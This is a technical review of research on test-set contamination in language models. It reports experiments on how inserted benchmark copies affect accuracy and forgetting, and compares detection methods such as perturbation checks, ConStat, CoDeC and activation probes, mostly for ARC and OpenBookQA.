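Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, to which they added questions from seven benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, MMLU and HellaSwag. About 6% of the questions came from ARC-Easy. They held out 10,000 questions and added each of the others 4, 12, 32 or 144 times (one passage of the paper gives 36 instead of 32). Each copy included the correct answer and matched the wording of the later test exactly. They inserted the copies at random positions in the training text. In the test, they counted the answer to which a model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

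The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the 2022 DeepMind model that popularized it.

| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
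| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Accuracy gains understate memorization, since a model would have answered some of the questions correctly anyway. A better measure is the share of otherwise missed questions that the copies turned into correct answers. If $a_0$ is the percentage correct without copies and $a_n$ the percentage correct with $n$ copies, this share is roughly

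$$m_n = \frac{a_n - a_0}{100 - a_0}$$

After seeing four copies of each question, the largest model correctly answered about 32% of the questions it would otherwise have missed. After 12 copies, it correctly answered about 63% of them. The smallest model correctly answered only about 10% of the questions it would otherwise have missed after seeing four copies. The measure doesn't count questions that the model both remembers and could have answered from general knowledge. ARC-Easy could contain many such questions, since the Anthropic assistant in the 2023 faithfulness tests got 96% of that set right without reasoning.

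Larger models also gained more from the same training text. After training on 7 billion tokens with four copies of each question, the 124-million-parameter model gained 5 points and the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 20.

The gain shrank as the model trained on more text. With 12 copies, the smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on about 5 billion tokens, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. When it trained on about 37 billion tokens, 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the gain was too small to detect.

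To see how the gain disappears, Bordt and colleagues added all the copies early in a long training run of the smallest model, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the questions it had seen, whatever the number of copies. After 12.5 billion more tokens, the difference was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times. But some of the advantage remained when the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

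Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, and less well when most of them came at the end. Developers usually shuffle web documents before training, which would tend to spread out copies from different websites.

The researchers then tested forgetting in OLMo-7B, an AI2 model with about 7 billion parameters. They took a partly trained version and inserted four copies of every question from ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks into its training data. Average accuracy rose by 17 points. Continuing the original training for 13% of the remaining steps removed 87% of that gain. On ARC-Easy, the model no longer differed significantly from the version that had never seen the extra copies. This is the most direct evidence on any of the science sets, and it suggests that a few copies midway through training have little lasting effect on a model of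 this size.

The larger model, with about six times as many parameters as the smaller one, needed about six times as much new text to forget the same amount.

Part of the reason for forgetting is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, the fraction of an early update that directly survives to step $T$ is

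$$w_t^T = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, about 5% of an update survives after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot questions faster than this formula alone predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They didn't test forgetting in any model above 7 billion parameters, so these estimates are rough.

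### Larger models with known numbers of copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on text from DCLM-baseline. They randomly chose which test questions to insert into this text and how many times each would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The inserted benchmarks included MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks) and PopQA (factual questions), but not ARC or OpenBookQA.

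In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. With 500 billion tokens, the same effect took more copies, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorized with fewer copies than the smaller one. The final model did not remember the copies when they all came in the first quarter of training, but it remembered more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues found a different result for spacing, perhaps because they compared questions whose copies happened to fall early or late in the same run.

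Wei and colleagues give most of their results for test questions as curves, but they report one number for invented biographies. After training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt supplied the rest of the text. It did much worse when given only the person's name, so a model can remember a fact with one prompt and fail to recall it with another.

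Multiple-choice answers are probably easier to remember than long answers, because the model only has to favor one option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted between 1 and 3,162 copies of a competition mathematics test into the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. When the models had to write out solutions, those that had seen up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those that had seen none, and scores jumped only at around 100 copies.

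Even one copy, however, noticeably raised the probability that almost all of these models assigned to the correct solutions. The increase was too small for them to reproduce a solution of hundreds of tokens, but a similar increase could determine which of four short options a model picks on ARC.

### Seeing the question without the answer

Some web pages contain a test question but don't say which option is right. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared exposure to test items with and without the answers. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 3.3 billion tokens in three versions: one with only the ordinary text, one with the text of the test items added, and one with the test prompts and correct answers added as well. They trained each version with three random seeds.

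| Test | Ordinary text | Test text added | Text and answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage), word-overlap score | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| News summaries, word-overlap score | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| MMLU, % correct | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), % correct | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |

On SQuAD, adding the answers as well as the text to the training data more than tripled the gain. The difference was in the same direction for the summaries, but smaller. Film reviews were an exception, though the model scored close to chance on them whatever text it was trained on.

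MMLU is the most similar of these tests to ARC, but the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, even with the answers in its training data. It probably could not handle questions that require a letter as the answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would remember the answers.

Jiang and colleagues also found that scores on several tests rose with the first copies but fell after about 10, and with 20 copies were in some cases worse than the original model's. Bordt and colleagues saw far larger gains and no such decline with up to 144 copies. The decline may occur only in models that can barely do the task.

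### What happens after pretraining

The assistants in the faithfulness tests had also been fine-tuned, which can bring back memories that seem to have disappeared. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* with models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They continued each model's pretraining on 25 billion tokens and included five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school math problems) and MBPP (Python exercises), in the first 2 billion. By the end of this pretraining, these models scored about the same as models that had trained without the copies.

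The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on the official training questions, which did not include the test questions. In most cases, a gap of about 2 to 4 points opened up between them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap appeared only on the tests the models had seen. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, a smaller gap also appeared on related tests.

These gaps are modest, and the error bars don't account for chance differences between training runs. Still, the gaps make it risky to conclude that nothing remains just because the accuracy gain has vanished. The result could apply to models fine-tuned on collections like FLAN, which include the official training questions of ARC and OpenBookQA.

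Fine-tuning can also make a model forget answers it has memorized. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the mathematics benchmark's training questions. This made the correct test solutions more probable for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, but less probable for those that had seen more. They attribute the decrease to the models forgetting the test solutions while learning the general task.

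The effect is larger when the fine-tuning data contains test questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), fine-tuning on such data raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.8 points more than clean fine-tuning did. Including the test questions in a short period of reinforcement learning made no significant difference.

### Training on paraphrased copies

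Training on rewritten copies of questions can raise scores as much as training on exact copies, but much of the gain may not come from remembering particular questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the items in each of three benchmarks, using either exact copies or rewritten versions, with worked reasoning for each item from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves in their original wording. The table gives the percentage correct, with results for the kind of rewriting that worked best on each benchmark.

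| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Rewritten: trained half | Rewritten: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

If the model had mainly memorized answers, it should have improved much more on the half it was trained on. On MuSR it improved by more than 20 points on both halves, so it had evidently learned how to approach that kind of problem. MBPP shows the clearest sign of memorization. Training on exact copies raised the model's score on the trained half by about 14 points more than on the other half, and this difference almost disappeared with rewritten copies.

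In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 5% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with rewritten MuSR items. They included four versions of each item, a number based on how often they had found equivalents of MBPP exercises in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher than models trained without the rewrites on the items they had seen in rewritten form, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR items. The models had seen each rewritten item 40 times across its four versions, far more than a single web copy would provide.

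Accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed near 50% while the model trained on ZebraLogic puzzles. The researchers used ARC-Challenge to check whether the training helped on other tasks, so the result doesn't show what effect paraphrased ARC questions would have.

The evidence on paraphrases in pretraining is more limited. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased MMLU questions, and the models could not answer the originals. However, their standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text got only about 28% of MMLU right, so this failure may again have more to do with the format than with memory. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could answer new questions about the people in them.

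### GPT-3's clean subsets

Most developers can't afford to retrain a large model without the suspect questions. GPT-3's developers instead compared its score on each full benchmark with its score on the clean items, those with no detected overlap with the training data. If memorized answers had inflated the full score, the clean score should have been lower. They inspected several benchmarks more closely because the clean score was lower or the overlap was very high. ARC and OpenBookQA were not among them, and the developers reported no evidence that contamination had affected the remaining benchmarks.

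This comparison could hardly have revealed memorization on the science sets, because so few of their items were dirty. If $d$ is the dirty share of a benchmark, the difference between the full score and the clean score is

$$a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{clean}} = d\,(a_{\text{dirty}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

On OpenBookQA, $d$ was 6.2%. If a model got 65% of the clean items right and had memorized every dirty one, its full score would be only 2.2 points higher than its clean score. On ARC-Challenge, where 2.7% of the items were dirty, a model that got half of the clean items right and had also memorized every dirty one would gain about 1.4 points.

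Comparing the dirty items with the clean ones would avoid this dilution, but OpenBookQA had only 31 dirty items. If true accuracy on them were 65%, the measured accuracy could be 17 points higher or lower by chance.

The labels are also unreliable. Some dirty items match pages that don't give the answer, and some clean items may have copies that the search missed. Jiang and colleagues showed that such labels can mislead, using a model whose training data contained every SQuAD test item and its answer. They sorted the items by their overlap with the training text, apparently without counting the copies they had inserted. The dirtiest group scored 10.2 and the cleanest 9.9, although the inserted copies had raised the model's overall score by more than two points. Comparing the groups could not reveal that gain because the model had seen both.

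A larger difference would not prove memorization either, because dirty items (those with web copies) may be easier. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean items than on the full set, but a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop. The smaller model had much less capacity to memorize, so the developers suspected that the dirty items were easier. The same could be true of ARC, because popular quiz questions probably cover the most commonly taught facts.

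### How likely is memorization for these questions?

Most models are unlikely to memorize the answer to a question that appears only once on the web. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single exposure raises accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points in a Chinchilla-optimal model with 774 million parameters, or about 6% of the questions it would otherwise miss. Longer training would reduce this effect, and many recent models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Memorization is even less likely if the page doesn't give the answer.

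The 175-billion-parameter assistant from the 2023 tests may be an exception. A Chinchilla-optimal model of that size would need 3.5 trillion tokens, probably more than the assistant trained on, given its date. Extrapolation from the forgetting experiments gives about 17 trillion tokens of new text for the assistant to lose all trace of a question. Those experiments used models of only up to 7 billion parameters, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that stray copies mattered more for this assistant than for smaller models with longer training.

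A large model is likely to memorize the answer to a question if a dozen or more copies of the question are spread through training and most of them include the answer. Few questions seem to be that common, since Bordt and colleagues usually found fewer than ten close matches in FineWeb-Edu even for the ARC-Easy questions with the most overlap. A larger collection would contain more copies, but also more text between them. The questions most likely to be memorized are old exam questions that many quiz sites have reused, and these are more likely to be in ARC than in OpenBookQA.

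Memorization is most likely when a developer fine-tunes a model repeatedly on the test questions with their answers. The model then sees them near the end of training, in much the same format as the test, and little new text follows to make it forget. The published counts for ARC and OpenBookQA don't cover fine-tuning data, so this is the hardest possibility to rule out for a model whose training data is secret.

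## How can memorized answers be detected by changing the questions?

A model that has memorized an answer may fail if someone changes the question slightly, while a model that has learned the science should still get it right. Researchers can use this to look for memorized answers in models whose training data is secret. The most thorough test of this kind on ARC-Challenge estimated that Llama 3 70B scored about 8 percentage points higher than its performance on similar new questions would predict. It found no significant excess for Llama 2 70B.

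Rewording the questions is a weak test because models often apply what they learned from the original to the reworded version. Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions works better, but new science questions that match the old ones are hard to write. The main studies of these methods tested ARC or other benchmarks but not OpenBookQA.

### The logic of a perturbation check

In a perturbation check, the tester changes a question in a way that should not matter to a model that understands it, then measures whether accuracy drops. The tester only needs to ask the model questions. The check can also detect answers memorized at any stage of training, including the fine-tuning that the published searches left out.

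The drop can be much smaller than the amount of memorization, because a model may remember an answer that it also knows. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share $r$ of the questions and would get a share $k$ of those right anyway. A change that makes the memories useless then lowers its accuracy by

$$\text{drop} = r(1-k)$$

A model that has memorized 30% of the answers but would get 90% of those right anyway loses only 3 points when the questions are changed. These checks are therefore least sensitive on easy questions, which is a particular problem for ARC-Easy. A small drop shows that a model's score hardly depends on memorized answers, but the model might still be using them on many questions, and its reasoning there could be post-hoc as a result.

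### Five ways to change one question

The OpenBookQA question about which item lets the most heat through can illustrate the main ways to change a question. The right answer is the steel spoon, and the wrong options are jeans, cotton candy and a cotton hat.

A tester could reword a question about heat conduction as "Through which of these would heat pass most easily?" If accuracy drops over many such rewordings, the model may have depended on the exact wording. But accuracy may also drop because the new wording is harder to understand or changes the answer. One automatic rewrite of the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" specified the United States, which made the official answer, that it depends on the country, wrong. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still have memorized the answer in a way that doesn't depend on the exact wording.

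Shuffling the options, for example by moving "a steel spoon" from B to D, can detect a model that has memorized the letter B, but not one that has memorized the answer's text. Accuracy can also drop because a model prefers certain positions, as with the small Pythia model that favored one letter. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options in ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 70B's answers stayed about as consistent, so memorized letters explain little of that consistency.

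The tester could also replace the jeans, the cotton candy and the hat with a ceramic mug, a glass jar and a wooden ruler. A model that recognized the question partly by its options might then fail, but so might one that had guessed the spoon because it was the only hard object. The new version is also more difficult because glass and ceramic conduct heat better than cotton. To avoid this, the new wrong options would have to be about as tempting as the old ones.

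Another approach is to hide one of the wrong options, such as "some cotton candy", and ask the model to fill it in word for word. Here an exact match, rather than a drop in accuracy, is the sign of memorization. A question about heat gives no particular reason to guess cotton candy, so a model that produces it has very likely seen the question with its options. Some options are easier to guess, though. If the other three are "solid", "liquid" and "plasma", a model can supply "gas" without having seen the question. Failure is weak evidence against memorization, because a model may remember only the right answer.

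Finally, the tester could change the situation so that another option becomes right, for example by making the spoon wooden and replacing the cotton hat with a steel helmet. A model that applies the same fact about metals should now pick the helmet, while one that memorized the answer would still pick the spoon. If a model's wrong answers to altered questions are mostly the old answers, memorization is a better explanation than general confusion. But a model could also pick the wooden spoon because spoons and heat often occur together in ordinary text.

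Changing the instructions can also change the results, even if the questions stay the same. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) identified 28 ARC-Easy questions on which small models did better than large ones. In a follow-up with seven models, asking for brief answers reduced the gap on such questions from 71 to 19 points. A tester who changes the questions should therefore keep the instructions and answer format the same.

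Hakim also rated ARC-Easy's contamination risk as low because different models' responses were all unique and varied in length. This is weak evidence, since two models that have memorized the same answer can still word their responses differently.

### How well do rewritten questions work?

To interpret a drop, a tester needs to know how much the same change affects models that have not memorized the questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, measured this for 20 ways of rewriting benchmarks, using ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They compared three scenarios:

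- **Clean:** a model that has not trained on the benchmark answers the original questions.
- **Contaminated:** the same model answers the original questions after training on them.
- **Mitigated:** the contaminated model answers the rewritten questions.

Each model was trained on the benchmark in two ways. Mild contamination meant one pass through the benchmark mixed with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples, and intensive contamination meant three passes through the benchmark alone.

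Overall accuracy can hide large changes, because a model may get different questions right before and after a rewrite. Sun and colleagues therefore compared results question by question. Let $R(M,D)$ be the list of right and wrong results for a clean model $M$ on the original benchmark $D$. Let $D^S$ be the rewritten benchmark, $M^D$ the contaminated model, and $H$ the share of questions on which two lists differ. Their two measures are

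$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - H\big(R(M,D),\,R(M,D^S)\big)$$

$$\text{resistance} = 1 - H\big(R(M,D^S),\,R(M^D,D^S)\big)$$

Fidelity is high if rewriting the questions changes few of a clean model's results. Resistance is high if training on the original questions changes few results on the rewritten ones. For each measure, the table shows the percentage of ARC-Challenge results that changed, so lower percentages mean higher fidelity or resistance.

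| Rewrite | Changed by the rewrite, clean models (%) | Changed by mild contamination (%) | Changed by intensive contamination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| Irrelevant text added | 7.6 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| Synonyms | 9.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Options shuffled | 15.0 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Options reworded | 14.4 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| More wrong options | 13.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Six changes combined | 28.1 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
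| New questions in a similar style | 23.7 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| New questions testing recall of basic facts | 23.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Shuffling the options changed 15% of the clean models' results, and even adding irrelevant text, such as a meaningless link, changed almost 8%. A changed result on a single question is therefore poor evidence of memorization. Some of these changes are from wrong to right, so accuracy would drop by less than the figures in the table.

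The rewrites also removed little of the effect of contamination. After mild contamination, training on the original questions changed about as many results on reworded questions as on the originals. Most rewrites reduced the effect of intensive contamination only from 13% to about 10%. New questions reduced it much more, but a language model wrote them and their answers, some of which were wrong. Across the five benchmarks in the study, no rewrite scored well on both measures.

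Memorized answers don't explain all of the changes after contamination. Mild contamination changed 4.9% of results even on new questions about different concepts, perhaps because fine-tuning taught the models something about the format or disturbed their knowledge. Another benchmark in the study, RepliQA, asks about invented people and places, so models can't answer from ordinary knowledge. Mild contamination changed 29% of results on the original RepliQA questions, but only about 3% once the researchers translated the questions into Chinese. On ARC-Challenge, translation made no such difference (8.9%, compared with 7.7%). Much of the change on ARC may therefore come from something more general than memory of the wording.

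The supposedly clean models may also have been contaminated. Sun and colleagues kept only models that passed three contamination tests, including the hidden-option test, but these tests can miss a lot of contamination, and DCLM-baseline alone contains about a third of ARC-Challenge. If the models had already memorized some answers, the experiment underestimates the effect of contamination.

### ConStat

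A better approach is to check whether a model does unusually well on the original questions compared with other models. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) introduces a statistical test for this that accounts for differences in difficulty between the new questions and the old ones.

The test measures the accuracy of about 20 reference models on both the original benchmark and a set of reference questions. It then uses the relationship between the two scores to predict the suspect model's score on the original. If the model does much better than predicted, its score is inflated.

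Let $S_D(M)$ be model $M$'s accuracy on the original benchmark and $S_{\text{ref}}(M)$ its accuracy on the reference questions. The estimated inflation is

$$\delta = S_D(M) - H\big(S_{\text{ref}}(M)\big), \qquad H = F_D^{-1}\circ F_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $F_{\text{ref}}$ converts accuracy on the reference questions into a rank among the reference models, and $F_D^{-1}$ converts that rank into accuracy on the original benchmark. The $H$ in this formula is unrelated to the one in the previous formulas. In an example from the paper, a model gets 60% of the reference questions right, which corresponds to 37% on the original benchmark. It actually gets 72% of the original questions right, so its score is inflated by 35 points.

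The researchers fit a smooth curve through the reference models' scores and include a model that guesses at random to extend the curve downward. They then repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled models and questions to see how much of the gap could be due to chance.

Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contamination, depending on which reference questions reveal the inflation. For ARC-Challenge, they used these:

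| Kind | Reference questions | What inflation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same questions, reworded by GPT-4 Turbo | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Sample-specific | About 1,000 new questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from ARC examples | The model does better on ARC's own questions than on similar new ones |
| Benchmark-specific | SciQ, another set of science questions | The model does better on ARC-style questions than on other science questions |

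Their definition of contamination includes any score inflation that doesn't carry over to the reference questions, whatever its cause. A developer could produce such inflation without training on any ARC questions, by training many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best ARC score. Only the first two kinds point to memorized items, and sample-specific inflation is the more useful sign, because a model that has memorized an answer can still recognize the question when it is reworded.

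To validate ConStat, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on one half of a benchmark at a time. The difference between a model's scores on the two halves showed how much the training had inflated its score. With new questions, ConStat detected 98% of the 61 contaminated models, and its estimates of the inflation closely matched the true values. With reworded questions, it detected 89% of the 46 models that had trained on exact copies of the originals.

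Comparing scores on the original and reworded test questions failed to detect memorization when models had trained on reworded copies. For example, training on reworded questions from GSM8K, the school math benchmark, inflated Llama 2 7B's score by 50 points. That comparison detected nothing, while a comparison with new questions estimated the inflation at 56 points. But the comparison with new questions can also miss mild memorization, as it did for one model whose score was inflated by about 5 points.

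On ARC-Challenge, none of the reference models showed syntax-specific inflation. The table gives sample-specific results for five models. The lower bound is the smallest inflation compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | Lower bound (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 69.0 | 7.6 | 4.6 | below 0.0001 |
| Yi 34B | 64.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.002 |
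| StableLM 2 12B | 59.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.007 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 59.0 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B (instruct) | 61.9 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 0.14 |

If memorized answers caused all of Llama 3 70B's inflation, the model would have scored about 61.5% without them, which would mean it had memorized the answers to about a fifth of the questions it would otherwise have missed. Bentham and colleagues ran their faithfulness tests on a model of the same family and size as Llama 2 70B, whose estimated inflation of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

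Other models' ARC scores looked inflated only in comparison with SciQ. Benchmark-specific inflation was 9 to 13 points for three Qwen 1.5 chat models (14, 72 and 110 billion parameters), 11 points for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, and about 22 points for three models from the top of a public leaderboard. None of these models had significant sample-specific inflation on ARC, so they did about as well as expected on new questions in ARC's style. Training on ARC's official training questions could produce this pattern even if the models hadn't memorized any test answers.

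A difference in format can also cause benchmark-specific inflation. Phi-2 had an estimated inflation of 39 points on GSM8K when the researchers used MathQA, a multiple-choice set, for comparison. They suspect this was because the model could write out its reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer immediately on MathQA.

ConStat's main limitation for ARC is that it measures inflation only relative to other models. Most of the reference models probably saw some ARC questions in web text. If the tested model memorized the same share of the answers as they did, its predicted score would include this advantage and its estimated inflation would be near zero. ConStat can therefore identify models that memorized more than usual, but it can't show that a typical model memorized nothing.

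### CoDeC

Another check changes the text before the question instead of the question itself. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduced Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which measures how well a model predicts the words of a question with and without another example from the same dataset before it.

A model that was not trained on OpenBookQA can learn features such as typical length and style from one of its questions, which should make the steel spoon question easier to predict. A model that was trained on OpenBookQA has already learned the style, so the example adds little and may disrupt its recall of the exact words.

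For a question $x$ and a randomly chosen example $x'$ from the same dataset, the change in confidence is the difference between two average log-probabilities per token:

$$\Delta(x) = \overline{\log p}\,(x \mid x') - \overline{\log p}\,(x)$$

The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions on which the extra example lowers the model's confidence. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, and scores below 60% as no evidence unless other models score much lower on the same dataset. In models with public training data, the scores almost perfectly separated datasets the models had trained on from those they had not.

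Zawalski and colleagues also scored more than 40 recent models on popular benchmarks, but not on ARC or OpenBookQA. Of the eight question sets in the 2023 faithfulness tests, they included only HellaSwag. On HellaSwag's test questions, three models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family scored between 64% and 72%, while no other model scored above 13%.

A high CoDeC score on OpenBookQA would be hard to interpret because CoDeC responds to a model's familiarity with the dataset as a whole. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its score also rose on MMLU questions it had not seen. A model trained only on OpenBookQA's official training questions might therefore get a high score on the test questions too.

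Comparing a model's scores on a benchmark's training and test questions can help detect memorized answers. A small Qwen 2.5 model scored 100% on the GSM8K training questions and 27% on the test questions. Its developers had deliberately trained it on the training questions and excluded any that overlapped heavily with the test questions.

CoDeC also reveals little about whether a model has memorized answers. The researchers recommend using only text that would certainly have been in the training data, such as the question without labels or instructions. A model could therefore score highly after training on thousands of quiz questions whose answers were on another page.

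A very varied dataset can cause false alarms, because a random example from it is little help even to a model that has never seen the data. This could affect ARC, where a question about minerals might come before one about barometers. Scores for datasets that models had not seen were usually below 20% but sometimes reached 60%, so comparing several models is important. Heavy training for chat can also distort scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a conversation.

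### Probing internal activations

If a model stores some trace of having seen a question, that trace might be detectable in its activations. Researchers have looked for such traces with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. For ARC, a probe would be trained to distinguish the test questions from a set of new questions. Success could mean that the model represents familiar questions differently.

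But the probe can use any difference between the two sets. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows this with WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages often used to test such methods. The passages that may be in a model's training data are older than those that can't be, so their topics and vocabulary differ. A classifier that looked for these differences without using the model under test was right about 86% of the time. A probe that does well on WikiMIA may therefore have learned to tell old text from new.

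Braun then tried better-matched sets, one from the Pile's training text and one from its validation text. The same kind of classifier did no better than chance. A probe of two small Pythia models trained on the Pile also found no sign of familiarity.

An even stricter test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had added a random half of PIQA's test questions to its training data. Because the split was random, the two halves should not differ systematically in style. The probe showed no reliable difference between them, even though the model had seen some of the questions 50 times. One of the four comparisons, for questions the model had seen only seven times, initially looked significant (p = 0.0075). After Braun accounted for uncertainty in a correction used by the method, the p-value rose to 0.07.

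This doesn't show that the model had forgotten the questions. Bordt and colleagues found large gains in accuracy at similar numbers of copies, so the probe may be less sensitive than a test of the answers.

Braun also warns against probing a model's activations after the correct answer appears. Those activations partly reflect how plausible the model finds the answer, so the probe could label an answer as memorized when the model simply knows it. For the steel spoon question, the probe should use activations from after the question and the four options, but before the model answers.

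Mismatched question sets are a problem for ConStat too, because exam writers wrote ARC's questions and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new ones. ConStat can correct for a difference in difficulty that affects all models equally, but some models may be particularly good at questions in GPT-4's style, for example because they trained on text that GPT-4 wrote. Testing whether a simple text classifier can tell the two sets apart would be an easy way to check how well they match.

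### Why science facts are harder to change than numbers

In arithmetic, a tester can change a question and its answer together. The answer to the AQuA problem about televisions is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. A program can replace these numbers with 25% and 40% and calculate the new answer, 10%. A model that can apply the method should still succeed, but one that has memorized 7.2% will fail. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also changes the data behind its problems so that memorized numbers no longer help.

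A few ARC questions also ask for a calculation, but most depend on a fixed fact. For example, steel conducts heat better than cotton, and a program can't change that fact and calculate a new answer. Changing "most heat" to "least heat" in the spoon question makes the jeans, the cotton candy and the hat all plausible answers. Replacing steel with copper keeps the spoon as the answer, so a memorized answer would still be right.

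A tester could ask the model to imagine a world in which cotton conducts heat better than steel. A model that memorized the original question might then fail, but so might one that has never seen it and relies on its knowledge of real materials. Questions about invented materials would avoid the conflict with real knowledge, but would no longer measure science knowledge. In all these cases, a model can reach the original answer by recalling either the fact or the question, and a change that stops one method from working tends to stop both.

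The alternative is to write a reference set of new questions about real facts. A good example from school math is GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 problems written to resemble those in GSM8K. The two sets are matched on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of the answers. According to Braun, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no gap.

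It is less clear what new questions should match when they test science facts. A question that requires recall has no obvious number of steps, and its difficulty for a model depends partly on how often the fact appears in the training data. Children might find two facts equally easy even though one appears on thousands of web pages and the other on a few. If the new questions used rarer facts, accuracy would drop even if the model had memorized none of the original answers.

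A writer who has never seen ARC could easily write a new question that closely resembles one of its questions. A model that had memorized the original might then answer the new question from memory too, and comparing its results on old and new questions would not reveal the memorization.

OpenBookQA would probably be easier to extend than ARC, because another team could repeat its question-writing process with new writers, but most of ARC's questions came from an anonymous partner. New exam questions could serve as a reference set for ARC, but someone would need to check that their difficulty and style match ARC's.

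Other existing datasets are not a safe substitute. SciQ has been public since 2017, so models may have memorized its answers too, which would hide memorization of ARC. Ideally, a benchmark's makers hold back a random part of it before release to serve as a reference set. Braun recommends this for future benchmarks, but it is too late for ARC and OpenBookQA.

A search for online copies could reduce some of these problems. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for a question and its answer, then uses a language model to judge whether the results contain the question itself rather than only the underlying fact. A tester could use this to divide ARC into questions with and without online copies, then reword both groups. If accuracy dropped more for the questions with copies, memorization would be a likely cause, as long as the two groups were equally difficult both before and after the rewording.

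### Comparing the checks

Connecting memorization with post-hoc reasoning requires identifying which questions a model has memorized. ConStat and CoDeC can't do this because they give one result for a whole dataset. Hiding an answer option or changing the situation in a question gives more direct evidence about that question, although ruling out chance would take several versions of each one.

| Check | Access needed | What it can catch | Main false alarm |
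|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Answers | Dependence on exact wording | A change in meaning or difficulty |
| Shuffling the options | Answers | Memorized letters | A preference for certain positions |
| Replacing the wrong options | Answers | Recognition of the original options | Harder options or the loss of a clue |
| Hiding an option | Answers | Word-for-word memory of the options | Options that are easy to guess |
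| Changing the situation | Answers | Old answers given when they are wrong | General associations, such as spoons with heat |
| ConStat with new questions | Answers from this model and about 20 others | More inflation than in other models | New questions that suit some models better than others |
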